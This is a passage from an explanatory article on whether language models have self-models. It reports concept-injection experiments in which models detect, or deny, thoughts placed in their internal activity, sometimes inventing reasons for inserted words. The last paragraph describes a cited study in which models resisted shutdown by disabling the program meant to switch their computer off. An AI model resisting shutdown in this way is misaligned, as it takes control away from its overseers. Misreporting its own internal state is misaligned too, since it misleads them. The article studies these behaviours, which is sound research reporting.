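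A general description of one's habits also belongs to the middle kind of self-model. A simpler explanation, though, is that training on risky choices may strengthen everything the model associates with boldness, including calling itself bold, without the model examining how it chooses. Across many models, self-descriptions and behaviour change together, but this correlation can't fully separate the two explanations.

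### Detecting a change from outside

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models could notice changes to their internal activity. He found a pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, such as bread, and added it while the model was processing an unrelated conversation. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

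With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Injections might have made the model more likely to say "yes", so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The injections didn't make it answer "yes" to these more often.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to check a word against its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own, which resembles the efference copy in flies and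 people. Marking one's own actions in this way is the weakest kind of self-model. The test also shows that changing the earlier activity can mislead the model about which words were its own.

Later experiments suggest that the ability is real but fragile. In December 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues also found a success rate of 20 per cent in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the wording or offered several concepts to choose from. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with an accuracy of up to 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A system can do that by detecting a disturbance without identifying its cause.

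In 2026, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied any injection, although its internal activity contained signs of one. When they gave the model accurate information about how such detection could work, the rate of reported detections rose from 0.3 to about 39 per cent, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent from its internal activity.

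All these experiments concern a model's outputs or internal activity, and none requires the strongest kind of self-model, in which the system represents itself as an object in the world. Shutdown tests come closer. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models with unfinished tasks resisted being shut down. In such experiments, a model learns that its computer is about to switch off, and sometimes disables the program that would do it. But the model doesn't have to recognise the computer as its own to do this. It might know only that the remaining tasks won't get done if the computer switches off, which would also be true if it were working on a computer other than its own.
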